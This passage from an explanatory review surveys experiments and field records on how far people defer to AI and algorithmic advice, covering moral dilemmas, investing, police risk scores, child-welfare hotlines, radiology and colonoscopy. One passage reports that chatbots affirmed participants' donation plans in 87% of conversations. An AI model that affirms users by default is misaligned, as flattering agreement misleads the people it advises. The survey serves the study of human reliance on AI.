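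Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others, including the one about the laptop, because few people will ever face a runaway trolley. In Study 1, 189 British participants read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, a supposed philosopher with a PhD. All participants answered on a 100-point slider between the selfish option and the generous one.

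Answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100) and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy. But the two advisers did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's answers. This is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 points in favour of one adviser to 13 points in favour of the other.

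Study 2 tested whether a bad record would make an AI less persuasive. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then tried "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. After three exchanges, everyone saw sensible-sounding advice to act either selfishly or generously in the original dilemma, and then answered it again.

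Participants noticed the difference in quality, rating the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50. Yet the selfish advice moved both groups about 18 points towards the selfish option. The generous advice moved people about 6 points the other way if AdviceAI had been useful, and 11 if it had been useless. The margin of error is small enough to rule out a large drop in the advice's influence because of the bad record.

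That could mean people were deferring without caring about the adviser's record. Or they may have been judging the arguments on their merits, since a good argument is no worse for coming from a bad adviser. Study 3 was designed to separate these explanations by changing the reasons. If the reasons persuaded people, a recommendation without any should have little effect, but if people were deferring, it should work about as well as one with reasons.

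All 663 participants in Study 3 used the helpful version of AdviceAI, and it always recommended the selfish option. One group saw the same reasons as before, such as the other things an extra $100 could pay for. Another saw the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma to keep the advice the same length. The last group saw absurd reasons, including the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel unappreciated if they are sold too cheaply.

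The bare recommendation made answers 7 points more selfish. Its effect was not significantly different from that of the recommendation with good reasons, so Landes and colleagues concluded that people were deferring. The absurd reasons made answers 7 points more generous, so people were at least checking the advice for obvious nonsense. Landes and colleagues think people accept moral advice if it "seems good enough".

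However, good reasons may have helped more than this suggests. The reported averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for the bare recommendation. The margin of error on that difference is about 4 points either way, so the reasons could have added nothing or doubled the effect. The trolley experiment is stronger evidence that reasons matter little, because advice without an argument worked at least as well in it. *Justification optional*, the published version of that experiment, suggests that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. But arguments did make the chatbot more persuasive on the factual questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

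A recommendation given without reasons can also change people's answers without any deference. Anyone who reads "sell the laptop for more money" can work out the reason themselves, and may give it more weight after being reminded of it. The study also had no group that answered twice without a recommendation, so some of the 7 points may come from people who would have changed their minds anyway.

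If these people were deferring, they deferred only slightly. Counting the selfish end of the slider as the advice, the bare recommendation had a weight of only about 0.1. Giving a helpful adviser that much weight is easy to defend on the total evidence view, though Hills would say it adds nothing to a person's understanding. It would be much harder to defend if the adviser had just given absurd advice, such as prescribing interpretive dance. But the advice in Study 2 came with reasons, and AdviceAI in Study 3 had a good record, so neither study shows whether people would follow a bare recommendation from an adviser they knew to be bad.

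### What disclosing the source did

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used real letters to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They had GPT-4 answer 20 of the letters in a similar style. In a pilot study, people who did not know which answer was which preferred GPT-4's to Appiah's 57% of the time. Only 11 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics made this comparison, and they chose GPT-4's answer 55.5% of the time. Approval from such experts is about as close as a moral adviser can get to a credential, and they rated GPT-4 roughly level with a professional.

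In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 658 people to three groups and analysed the responses of 642. The first group saw only the letters and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the letters. The second group read both answers, labelled with their sources, and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read the answers without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

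The labels therefore lowered the AI's share of choices by about seven percentage points. The wording was identical with and without them, so some participants must have considered who was giving the advice as well as the reasons. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that this hesitation is natural, because people want advice from someone "who has suffered, who has loved, who has experienced life".

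The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is harder to interpret because, as Meincke and colleagues point out, the question had changed. People were first asked whose advice they would rather receive, then which answer was more useful. For four letters, reading the answers made people less likely to choose the AI. These letters tended to be less emotional, and Appiah's answers gave clear instructions while GPT-4's were more abstract. The study measured only which advice people preferred, so it can't show whether the label would have changed their own moral judgements.

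### Advice to lie for money

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues tested whether advice changes what people do when honesty costs them money. Their 1,817 participants each rolled a die in private and reported the number, knowing that a tenth of them would receive 50p for each point they reported. Before reporting, most read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. Other participants had written some of the texts, and GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, had generated the rest.

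Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some lied without encouragement. When participants didn't know whether the author was human or AI, text encouraging them to lie raised the average to 4.59 if an AI had written it and 4.58 if a human had. Telling participants that an AI had written the text made no difference, with an average of 4.61.

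Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whether it came from the AI (4.00) or from people (3.92). The estimate for the AI is imprecise, and its advice could have removed about half of the excess over 3.5. But if people had been deferring to the adviser, advice to be honest should have worked too. They seem to have used the encouragement to lie as an excuse. Those who had read it rated lying as more justifiable than those who had read the advice to be honest (41 against 28 out of 100), and as more common. Someone who follows advice only when it pays is still acting on their own preferences, which is a different failing from letting a machine decide.

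### Whether the changes last

These experiments measured people's answers within minutes of the advice. Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects they found would fade quickly, because people seemed to be responding to superficial features of the advice. They contrast this with an experiment on conspiracy theories, in which conversations with a chatbot reduced belief by an average of 20%, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. However, those conversations were longer and were about factual claims.

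People may also change their answer to a dilemma without changing their moral view. Someone who becomes slightly more willing to let down an uncle over a laptop may treat the next promise exactly as before. Researchers could check by bringing people back weeks later and giving them a new dilemma that involves the same principle. This would also test Hills's claim, because people who had understood the reasons should handle the new case better than people who had only accepted the verdict. The test would need a comparison group that received no advice, to allow for verdicts that would have changed anyway.

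Years of consulting the same system could have effects that a single session can't reveal. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* raises the possibility of a feedback loop, in which a model learns a moral leaning from what people write and reinforces it through its advice. ChatGPT's contradictory answers in 2022 pushed people in opposite directions, so their effects would partly have cancelled out across many users. If a model always leaned the same way, even a small effect on each user could shift opinion across a population.

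## What people say about AI advice and what they then do

Most of the people who read ChatGPT's verdict on the trolley problem denied that it had influenced them, though their answers suggested it had. Surveys rely on the same kind of self-report when they ask people whether they trust AI, whom they would rather consult and how carefully they check its answers. To find out whether the replies match behaviour, researchers have to measure what the same people do when they receive advice.

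### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Long before chatbots, researchers studied this question using statistical forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named one pattern algorithm aversion. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) summarises it as people discounting an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the algorithm outperforms humans. Logg and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in other settings and called it algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines this as people following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person, though they know little about how the algorithm works. Experts tend to resist algorithms more than other people do.

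Both findings can be true, because people may start out impressed by an algorithm and turn against it once they see it make mistakes. This is underreliance if the alternative is less accurate. For example, someone doubles her errors if she stops using a forecast that is wrong 10% of the time and relies instead on a colleague who is wrong 20% of the time.

A later meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), examines when people prefer AI and when they are averse to it. It covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Coders rated how capable AI seemed at the task in each study and how much the task called for personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable than humans and the task needed no personal treatment, as in predicting sales. "AI aversion occurs when either of these conditions is not met," said Jackson Lu, one of the researchers,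 in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. Both conditions depend on how people see the AI and the task, so their preferences will match an AI's reliability only if they judge it accurately.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If someone drew one person's response to an AI and another's response to a human at random, the human would get the more favourable response about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that the aversion is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. For example, an experiment is biased towards the human adviser if it introduces them as a seasoned professional but leaves out the algorithm's record.

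### Investing with advice from a human or an AI

In November 2026, City St George's, University of London announced three investment experiments by Andreas Kappes and colleagues under the title *Dislike of AI Doesn't Deter Its Influence*. More than 1,250 people took part, with real money at stake. Most preferred human advice, yet human and AI advice influenced their decisions about equally.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso and Kappes, 2023) describes the measures used in what appear to be the first two experiments, with 138 and 578 participants. People first rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), with 50 meaning no preference. They then played an investment game of 32 rounds in the first experiment and 26 in the second. In each round, they chose how much to invest, saw advice from either an AI or a human, and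 chose again.

The average preference was 56.78, so "dislike" overstates what these people felt. The average weight of advice was 0.43, which means that someone who had planned to invest £400 and was advised to invest £600 would typically have settled on £486. Musso and Kappes found no difference between the two advisers in either experiment. If half of the 578 people had each adviser, and their individual averages had a standard deviation of about 0.25, the second experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.06. A large difference is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

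People who strongly preferred one kind of adviser did give its advice more weight, so the conference abstract of *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* goes too far in concluding that preference and use of advice are "independent of each other".

A simple explanation for the gap between preference and behaviour is that the preference question asked people to choose between two advisers, but in the game they had only one and had to decide what to do with its advice. Someone can prefer one adviser and still follow the other when it is the only one available. People's stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did, probably because the intention question was about the same choice they faced in the game.

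If the two advisers were equally good, people were right to give them equal weight and would have lost money by acting on a preference for humans. The equal weighting is worrying only for people with good reason to distrust AI, because it suggests that mild distrust may do little to protect them.

### Financial advice that should have put people on guard

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose that fund by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers gave participants a good reason to distrust it by presenting it as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest.

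An adviser with a stake in the answer deserves less weight than one without, but these participants gave both the same weight. Some trust in a bank's chatbot may still be sensible, since a bank can profit from recommending a good product. Paid human advisers also steered participants towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively than the chatbot did. The chatbot and the human advisers presumably made different arguments, so this comparison cannot show that people yield more to a machine because it is a machine.

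Distrust does sometimes reduce AI's influence. Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, ran four experiments with 3,600 Americans, who had money at stake in their answers. Participants changed their expectations about investment returns less in response to an analyst's forecast when the analyst had used AI, and they found the AI-based forecasts less credible. These credibility ratings concerned the forecast itself, whereas Musso and Kappes measured a general preference between kinds of adviser. Trust in AI also predicted who followed wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. Self-reports can therefore help predict behaviour, but asking people how believable the advice is seems to predict it better than asking whom they would rather consult.

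### Ratings of the same advice under different labels

Osborne and Bailey (2025), in *Me vs. the machine?*, studied personal advice in five experiments with 1,195 people. In the first, participants said whether they would prefer advice from an AI or a human on ten topics, using the same kind of scale as Musso and Kappes. The average score was 62.87, which leans towards human advice. Topic averages ranged from 46.08 for technology and software, the only topic on which people leaned towards AI, to 80.61 for dating and relationships. Finance averaged 63.08.

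Osborne and Bailey then chose the topic on which people were most averse to AI. They collected advice on a dating problem from 95 online workers and one answer from ChatGPT. Another 168 people each rated ChatGPT's answer and one of the workers' without knowing who had written either. In a further experiment, everyone read ChatGPT's answer, but some thought another online worker had written it. These are the average ratings, where higher is better:

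| | Worker's advice, no label | ChatGPT's advice, no label | ChatGPT's advice, labelled as a worker's | ChatGPT's advice, labelled as ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 5.23 | 5.89 | 5.85 | 5.30 |
| Quality | 4.98 | 6.02 | 5.74 | 5.41 |
| Authenticity | 5.62 | 6.01 | 5.78 | 5.02 |

People who said they would much rather hear from a human might therefore rate ChatGPT's advice higher if nobody told them the source. Naming ChatGPT as the source lowered all three ratings, and authenticity fell the most, by 0.59 standard deviations. Even when labelled, ChatGPT's answer scored about as well for effectiveness as the workers' unlabelled advice, and better for quality. Different people gave those ratings in separate experiments, so the comparison is rough. The workers were also not counsellors, and a good friend might have given better advice than they or ChatGPT did.

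The ratings depended on what people had to compare the advice with. Participants who wrote their own advice before reading ChatGPT's rated ChatGPT's higher in quality than those who read it first (5.74 against 5.46), and rated their own as more authentic (6.45 against 6.18). Participants in this experiment knew that ChatGPT had written the advice and judged it about as effective as their own. In the next experiment, participants thought a person had written it and judged it more effective than their own.

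Osborne and Bailey measured opinions and intentions. Participants were 0.33 standard deviations less willing to recommend following the advice when they knew it was ChatGPT's, but nobody had to act on it. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* suggests that this matters, because people who only evaluated advice thought AI's was as good as a human's, while those who had to decide whether to follow it preferred the human's. For instance, people rated health plans from AI as highly as plans from humans, but were more likely to adopt one that a human recommended.

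In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, chatbots scored about 0.9 standard deviations above human advisers for trustworthiness and for how convincing their advice was, but they did not have more influence on donations. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to a chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after no advice. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between chatbots and human advisers runs from about £8 less with the chatbot to £3 more.

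One reason may be that the chatbots affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who are told their plan is good have little reason to change it, however highly they rate the adviser. Chatbots and human advisers also suggested almost the same amount when they suggested one, averaging £36.70 and £35.90 respectively.

Participants said the chatbots had changed their minds slightly more than the human advisers had. Their donations did not show this difference, even after the researchers allowed for what each person had first planned to give. The participants may still have been right, because if advice led some people to give more and others to give less, those changes would offset each other in the average.

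### How a dismissive attitude can leave people open to persuasion

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes one way a low opinion of AI could make people easier to persuade. Tomaino and his colleagues had participants discuss a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to a fellow participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

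In pilot studies, people said that AI was hard to persuade. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was "effectively hard-coded", in Tomaino's words, so they saw little point in arguing with it. But arguing back also reminds people of their own reasons, so those who didn't argue left the AI's arguments unanswered.

The same model wrote the replies in both groups, so better arguments from the AI cannot explain the difference. However, the topic was mild, and people may argue harder with a machine about something they care about. The finding also complicates Deutsch and Gerard's idea that machines should exert little social pressure. People may feel no need to please a machine but still yield to it because they also feel no need to defend themselves against it.

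People's stated preference for human advisers can also depend on what they need to discuss. MIT Sloan reports that in three experiments by So, Sussman and Yang, most people preferred a human adviser to an equally competent AI and would pay more for one, but they preferred the AI when they had to reveal something embarrassing. A survey limited to ordinary problems would therefore underestimate how often people turn to AI with the problems they find hardest to discuss.

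### What knowledge workers report about their own thinking

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information. The workers described 936 real tasks for which they had used generative AI. Those who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who had more confidence in their own ability reported more.

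The survey measured how much effort people said they had made, not whether they had checked the AI's work or whether the result was right. A worker may report less effort because she has stopped checking, which may be overreliance, or because the AI did a tedious job well and left little to check, which is probably sound reliance. Her survey answer would be the same in both cases. The link with confidence is also hard to interpret, because someone who thinks of herself as careful may report both high confidence in her own ability and a lot of critical thinking.

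People also seem to think that it is mostly others who rely on AI. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026), a PsyPost article, describes research in which people heavily overestimated how much others rely on AI to communicate, compared with themselves. If everyone in a group reports relying on AI less than the others do, some of them must be wrong about themselves or about the others, but we can't tell which from their answers alone.

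Widespread fear of AI doesn't necessarily mean that people avoid using it. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. The most worried people in those countries may not be the ones who use AI every day.

### Whether people can tell that they decided for themselves

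Someone who says "I made up my own mind" could mean that the advice did not change her answer. She cannot be sure of that, because she never observes what she would have chosen without it. Greubel and colleagues found that the chatbot led almost 30 people in every 100 to choose the worse fund when they would otherwise have chosen the better one. They cannot identify those people, because some others would have chosen the worse fund anyway. If everyone who chose it said the decision was their own, some would be right, but neither they nor the researchers could easily tell who.

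Musso and Kappes's design is better because each person commits to a figure before seeing the advice. If a participant then moves from £400 to £486, researchers can see how much she changed her answer. This is an imperfect measure of the advice's influence, since some people would adjust their figure on second thoughts anyway. But researchers could ask her how far she thinks the advice moved her and compare her answer with the actual change.

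She could also mean that she had weighed the advice and found it good, which is all Wolff required of someone who takes advice. An investor who changes her figure by £86 for reasons she can explain may have decided for herself in this sense, even though she would have chosen differently without the advice. So we can't tell whether someone used her own judgement just by checking whether her answer changed. Her reasons may not show it either, because people can think of a reason after they have already changed their answer, and it may feel the same to them as one they had beforehand.

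The gap between what people say about AI advice and what they do with it matters most on Gerald Dworkin's account, because people cannot endorse deference they haven't noticed. If someone who believes she ignores AI saw a record showing that she had moved 43% of the way towards its advice, she might be alarmed, or she might decide that the advice was good and keep following it. We would learn more about her autonomy from either response than from her earlier claim to distrust AI. On Raz's account, she would also need to know whether the advice had improved her investments.

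## Records of real decisions by officials, doctors and chatbot users

An investor in an experiment can lose a few pounds by following bad advice, but a police officer who accepts a bad risk score may leave a woman without protection. Higher stakes might make people defer less, or might make them defer more because they can cite the machine's score to justify their decision if things go wrong. Records of real decisions could help to settle this, but most include only the machine's recommendation and the person's final decision.

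### Spanish police and the VioGén score

When a woman in Spain reports domestic violence, a police officer asks her questions and enters the answers into a program called VioGén, which gives her a score from no risk to extreme risk. The police base her protection on this score. They discreetly check on women with the lowest scores from time to time and give those with the highest an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers may change the score, but Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that they keep it in 95% of cases, and concludes that the decision "is being left to an algorithm".

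The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study, according to AlgorithmWatch. The government has since announced a major overhaul of the programme, in January 2025 (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

It also doesn't establish what Eticas concludes from it. Suppose that officers working alone would have chosen the program's risk level in a share *m* of cases, and that they gave way to it in a share *d* of the rest. They would then keep the score in this share of cases:

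*m* + (1 − *m*)*d*

If officers would have agreed with the program 95% of the time anyway, an agreement rate of 95% means they never gave way. If they would have agreed 80% of the time, they gave way in three quarters of their disagreements with it. If they would have agreed 50% of the time, they gave way in nine tenths of their disagreements.

The procedure also produces some agreement. Officers supply the answers that determine the score, so an officer who fears for a woman's life could answer the doubtful questions in a way that raises it, and then would not need to change it. AlgorithmWatch mentions only that officers can raise the score. If they can't lower it, an officer who thinks it is too high has to leave it unchanged and will be recorded as agreeing.

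Lack of time would have the same effect. An officer with a queue of cases may keep the score because she has no time to form her own view. She is deferring because of her workload rather than trust in the program, so more staff might change her behaviour when a warning about algorithms would not.

Rules can also keep overrides low. From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, describes rules that made it difficult to change someone's profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the system also denied unemployed people a right of appeal. Clerks may therefore have left profiles unchanged even when they disagreed with them.

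The Spanish figure also does not show whether officers were right to keep the score. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused to open the algorithm to an outside audit.

### Data that would separate deference from agreement

The most useful records show the person's first answer, the machine's answer, the person's final answer and the correct answer for each case. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026) includes all four for 1,300 assessments of ear images that clinicians made in a research setting. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these (79%) and were right in 379 of those 395. They rejected the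 AI's diagnosis in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

These counts show, within limits, how well the clinicians told good advice from bad. When the AI contradicted them, they followed at least 84% of its right diagnoses and at most 33% of its wrong ones. They deferred often, but much more often when the AI was right. An archive of final diagnoses alone would have shown up to 89% agreement with the AI, but not how often the clinicians had deferred to right and wrong advice.

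The same record shows that rejecting the AI's diagnosis isn't always a sign of better judgement. Professors of otology rejected it in 34% of disagreements and were right in 42% of those cases. Junior residents rejected it in 20% of disagreements and were right in only 8 of 48 cases (17%). In 33 cases, clinicians abandoned a correct first diagnosis even though the AI had supported it, which shows that people change some answers without any advice to do so.

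Asking officials for a first answer takes time and may change how they work. Researchers can instead hide the machine's answer from some people at random. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared doctors who could see an AI's diagnoses with doctors who could not. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its diagnosis gave the same wrong answer in 56.9% of cases, compared with 40.4% for doctors who did not see it. Most of the apparent deference may therefore have been mistakes the doctors would have made anyway. The remaining 16.5 points could be due to chance (p = 0.09). *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* also found shared mistakes outside medicine, where people's first answers already matched 26% of the AI's wrong answers.

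Outcomes are the hardest thing to record. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a review of AI advice to teams of cancer specialists, warns that a team may be wrong, so its agreement with a recommendation does not make the recommendation correct. It also describes teams that overruled guideline-based advice for good reasons that nobody had given the AI, such as a patient's other illnesses or preferences. An auditor who scored those overrides against the guidelines would have counted them as mistakes.

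### A faulty score at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers see what officials do with wrong scores. Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20, based on official records, that estimated the risk of a child being removed from home or reported again. If the estimated risk of removal was high enough, the program labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

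The fault fed wrong values, often zeros, into the program. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that had the label by mistake. They did better when a score was too low. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Among the families investigated in that range, social workers then opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the others.

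The workers may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They had heard the call, could look up the correct records, and had learned to make these decisions before the program existed, so many may have simply judged the case on what they knew. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers who have always had the program might do worse.

A "wrong" score here means one that differs from what the program should have calculated, whether or not it was right about the child. For the cases workers investigated, the outcomes suggest that their departures from low scores were usually sensible. Nobody visited the families workers screened out, so the data can't show how many children they missed.

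It is also hard to tell how much the scores influenced the workers. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the program arrived and 71% afterwards, a rise that De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute to the program. Yet after it arrived, workers investigated such cases at about the same rate whatever score they saw. Something else about the program's introduction, such as closer attention to the records, may therefore have produced the rise.

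The gap between 66% and 57% is modest, like the one Shaw and Nave found between how often people followed a chatbot's right and wrong answers. But the hotline workers, who had to ask a supervisor if they wanted to reject the program, still followed it much less often than Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers followed the chatbot. The workers also had information that the program lacked. Similarly, Jones and colleagues' students resisted a discredited chatbot much better on questions they knew something about.

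Judges in the United States often use their own judgement instead of following risk scores. Reformers expected the scores to reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial, but in the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, the effect was small or absent, largely because judges varied so much in how closely they followed the scores. Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky found that judges overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was black, so some overrides made the treatment of black and white defendants less equal. When people in Maryland miscalculated recommended sentences, judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

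### Radiologists and physicians given wrong advice

Researchers can't ethically give doctors wrong advice about real patients, so the evidence on doctors mostly comes from old scans and invented cases. In the best-known experiment, reported in Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), 27 radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They believed an AI system had suggested a grade for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

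A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

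That comparison understates the harm done by wrong advice, because half of the recommendations in the first group were sound. If those doctors did as well as the others on the three sound cases, their accuracy on the three faulty ones was about 62%, or 54% using the trial's adjusted figures. This makes a rough comparison with the puzzle experiment possible:

| Participants | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Gap |
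|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave's online participants | 71.0% | 31.5% | 40 points |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 points |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 points |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 points |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 90.5% | 54–62% (estimated) | 29–37 points |

The laboratory and clinical results both clearly show that professional training doesn't make people immune to wrong advice. The exact gaps are harder to compare, because the puzzle-solvers and physicians could leave the advice unopened, whereas the radiologists saw a suggestion with every scan. The mammography experiment also had no unaided readings, so we can't tell how many of the errors radiologists would have made alone.

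The radiologists had some reason to trust the system, since it had been right ten times in a row. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

A pilot study published in *Radiology* in July 2026 avoided both problems. Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, of the cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers had found many of these cancers without help, so shared error cannot explain the drop. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked slightly less thoroughly with AI, making 0.44 fixations a second instead of 0.47.

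The tool's false alarms had the opposite effect. On healthy scans that the tool had marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Low scores from the tool may have reassured them. On one scan, it scored its marks only 35 and 10 out of 100, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six without AI to two with it. But all ten readers worked without AI first, so something other than the AI could explain the improvement.

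Inexperienced scan readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked. The least experienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience also helped the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but even the most experienced were right on fewer than half of the scans when the suggestion was wrong.

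How an AI presents its answer may matter as much as who reads it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), doctors followed about 25% to 31% of a model's wrong diagnoses when it gave a standard answer, and 63% to 80% when it listed several possible diseases. Doctors may trust a longer list more because it seems more thorough. But a longer list is also more likely to include a wrong diagnosis the doctor already had in mind, so deference may not explain the whole difference.

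Doctors can also underuse good advice. The report on simulated consultations cites an earlier randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Doctors who rely on an AI for long enough might lose some of the skill they need to notice its mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this in four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6 percentage points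 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the drop. But the share of women among the patients fell from 62% to 55%. Doctors find adenomas more often in men, so detection should have risen, which makes the drop more convincing.

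Zhou notes two other gaps that are harder to dismiss. The study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and it didn't make clear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. If doctors had tended to use AI on the patients most likely to have growths, detection among the rest would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The number of advanced adenomas that doctors found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

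A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
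|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found that neither group had become better or worse at working alone.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. They also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm, so they could have missed a decline in finding those. For experienced doctors, the trial hasn't ruled out a moderate loss, because the 95% confidence interval includes a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp.

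If the loss lasts only while doctors use AI, it still affects them when they are supposed to be checking the AI's results. A doctor who searches less carefully because the AI usually finds the growths will miss more of the ones it doesn't find, as seems to have happened with the mammogram readers.

### What Claude's users hand over

Hospitals and police forces keep a record of the final decision, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband seldom tells it what she did next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for warning signs within conversations. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025.

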